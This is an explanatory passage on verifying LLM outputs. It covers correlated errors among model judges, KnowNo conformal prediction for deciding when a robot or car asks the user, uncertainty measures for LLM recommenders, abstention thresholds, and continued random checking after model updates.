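Using a different company's model as the judge helps only if the two models err on different cases, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising,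 because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

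n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge clearly beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, and a panel checking hotel names might do better.

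A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the fast judge from the tests of Alpamayo's stated reasons, at grading against a rubric. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently.

A check with its own source of information, such as a timetable or a laser scan, avoids this problem. If the only available check is another model, Samani and Atkeson recommend testing both models on the same cases with known answers, because their agreement alone will make them look more reliable than they are.

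### Asking the user when several options remain

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. If someone asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, another model cannot reliably determine which one they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask the user.

The language model first proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, which gives a probability for each. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for them using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases:

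1. Collect N example requests for which people have marked the correct option.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call this score q.
4. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
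5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the user.

With 20 examples and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, because 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. If that score is 0.70, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. When a driver says "turn off the lights", the model might give a probability of 0.58 to the reading lights and 0.36 to the headlights. The system keeps both options, so the car asks which lights the driver means. If the driver says "turn off the reading lights" and the model gives that option 0.93, the system keeps only that option and the car turns them off.

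The 19th score works because a new request that resembles the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Its score has 21 possible positions, and in 19 of them it is no higher than the 19th smallest score. The correct option therefore stays in the set at least 19/21 (90.5%) of the time. Using the 18th score would guarantee only 85.7%.

This percentage is an average over all the sets of examples a designer might collect. With only 20 examples, about one set in 100 would give a threshold that keeps the correct option 71% of the time or less. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of sets.

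In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot's plan was correct 87% of the time with KnowNo, compared with 62% when the robot always took the most probable option. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67% of cases, partly because the researchers had made many requests ambiguous. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. A weaker model therefore leads to more questions instead of more errors, as long as the method's assumptions hold.

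### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same mix of situations as the examples, and that the user answers its questions correctly. It also assumes that the robot has correctly identified its surroundings and can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. In a car, a garbled transcript would break the assumption that the input is correct before the model scored any options.

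The guarantee is also an average over requests. Suppose one request in ten is unusual, and a car handles 97% of routine requests correctly but only 27% of unusual ones, which still meets a 90% target overall. If the carmaker then launches the car in a country where three requests in ten are unusual, the success rate falls to 76%. The threshold stays the same, and the method does not detect that the guarantee no longer holds.

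A new version of the model can have the same effect. If the update makes the model give its first choice a higher probability, whether or not that choice is right, a wrong option may be the only one that passes the threshold. The car would then ask fewer questions, which drivers might see as an improvement. The carmaker has to collect new scores and recalculate the threshold after every update.

The method needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples for an error rate of ε. That is 99 examples for a rate of 1% but 999,999 for one in a million, so the method is impractical where errors must be very rare. KnowNo suits ambiguous requests whose consequences are tolerable, but a command that could turn off the headlights at night also needs a fixed rule.

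### Recommenders that decline to recommend

When a recommender is uncertain, it can also ask the user a question or show ordinary search results instead. Both require a measure of uncertainty that separates good recommendations from bad ones. A model's stated confidence barely helped with this in the catalogue tests described earlier. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating the general quality of a recommendation instead of the chance that the item was in the catalogue.

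Repeating the request gives more information about how far to rely on a model's output. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025) had models rank 20 films for each user five times, either with the same prompt or with small changes to its wording, the order of the films or the length of the user's history. The quality of a user's recommendations typically varied by about 30% between attempts, or 10% to 20% after the researchers trained the models for the task. Users whose rankings changed least got the best recommendations.

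Five attempts take five times as much computation as one, so Kweon and colleagues also estimate uncertainty from a single attempt. They use each film's predicted probability of being first to estimate the probability of every possible ranking. If films A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.3. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero if one ranking is certain and highest if all are equally likely.

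They then divide the total uncertainty into two parts. *Recommendation uncertainty* comes from the difficulty of the choice itself, for example when a user's tastes are hard to infer. *Prompt uncertainty* comes from how the system words the request. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Asking the user a question may reduce recommendation uncertainty, while a developer can reduce prompt uncertainty by changing the prompt. Including more of the user's history sometimes increased the uncertainty.

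Consistent answers can also be misleading. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* that 46% of the rankings by a small Llama model repeated or reversed the order in which the prompt listed the items. Such a model could ignore the customer's tastes and still give the same answer every time the prompt is repeated. Shuffling the items between repetitions would expose this.

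Wu and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty in recommendations of news, books, films and local businesses. They counted a ranking as a failure if the item the user chose was not among the top ten of 20. The order of the measures from best to worst changed when they switched from the Llama model to Qwen. One of the best was the probability that the model gave to its top ten items as a group, but its advantage shrank when the chosen item was unpopular. A shop therefore needs to compare the measures again when it changes models, and it should test its chosen measure separately on obscure products.

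*EviRank* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole list can also hide which positions are unreliable. If eight recommendations are sound and two are doubtful, it is better to remove the two than to discard the list.

Once a shop has a useful measure, it still needs a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that controls the error rate among the answers a system gives. The method tests possible thresholds on examples with known answers, calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. For example, with a target of 5%, if 400 example answers pass a threshold and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2.5% and the 95% upper limit is about 4.2%, so the threshold qualifies. If 15 are wrong, the observed rate is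 3.75%, still below the target, but the threshold fails because the upper limit is nearly 6%.

Setting the threshold outside the model also avoids relying on the model's own decision to abstain, which can depend on the answer options in the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option made every model tested abstain much more often. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on.

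### Why a system has to keep checking

A system learns about a model's errors only from the outputs it checks or whose results it observes, so checking remains useful even after the model has been reliable for months. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a system that stops validating block-stacking plans once most of them prove valid. If the plans later get worse, the system has no new evidence, so its estimate of their reliability stays as high as before.

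Suppose a travel app produces 100,000 itineraries a day, of which 0.5% contain a serious error. The company stops checking them, and an update to the model then raises the error rate to 5%. The app now sends out 5,000 bad itineraries a day instead of 500, while the company's records still show 0.5%. If the company had kept checking a random 1%, it would have found about 50 errors a day instead of about five, and would have noticed the change on the first day. For an app with 1,000 itineraries a day, checking 1% would mean only ten checks a day. Its company would go from finding an error every 20 days to one every two days, and might need a week or more to be sure that the rate had changed.

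The sample of itineraries that a company checks has to be random. If it checked only those the model marks as doubtful, it would miss an update that makes the model produce wrong itineraries without marking them. The company can still check risky cases more often if it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. For example, if it checks every mountain hike but only 1% of city trips, each error in the city sample should count as 100 errors.

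The same problem can keep a good model out of use, because a shop that stops using a model after poor results won't find out if a later version has improved. Samani and Atkeson suggest sending a small share of requests to each alternative, or testing the alternative on the same requests without using its answers. They also suggest giving older results less weight, in case a model changes without notice. After a known update, the shop should estimate the error rate again and record what else changed, because a new prompt or a new set of customers could also explain a difference.
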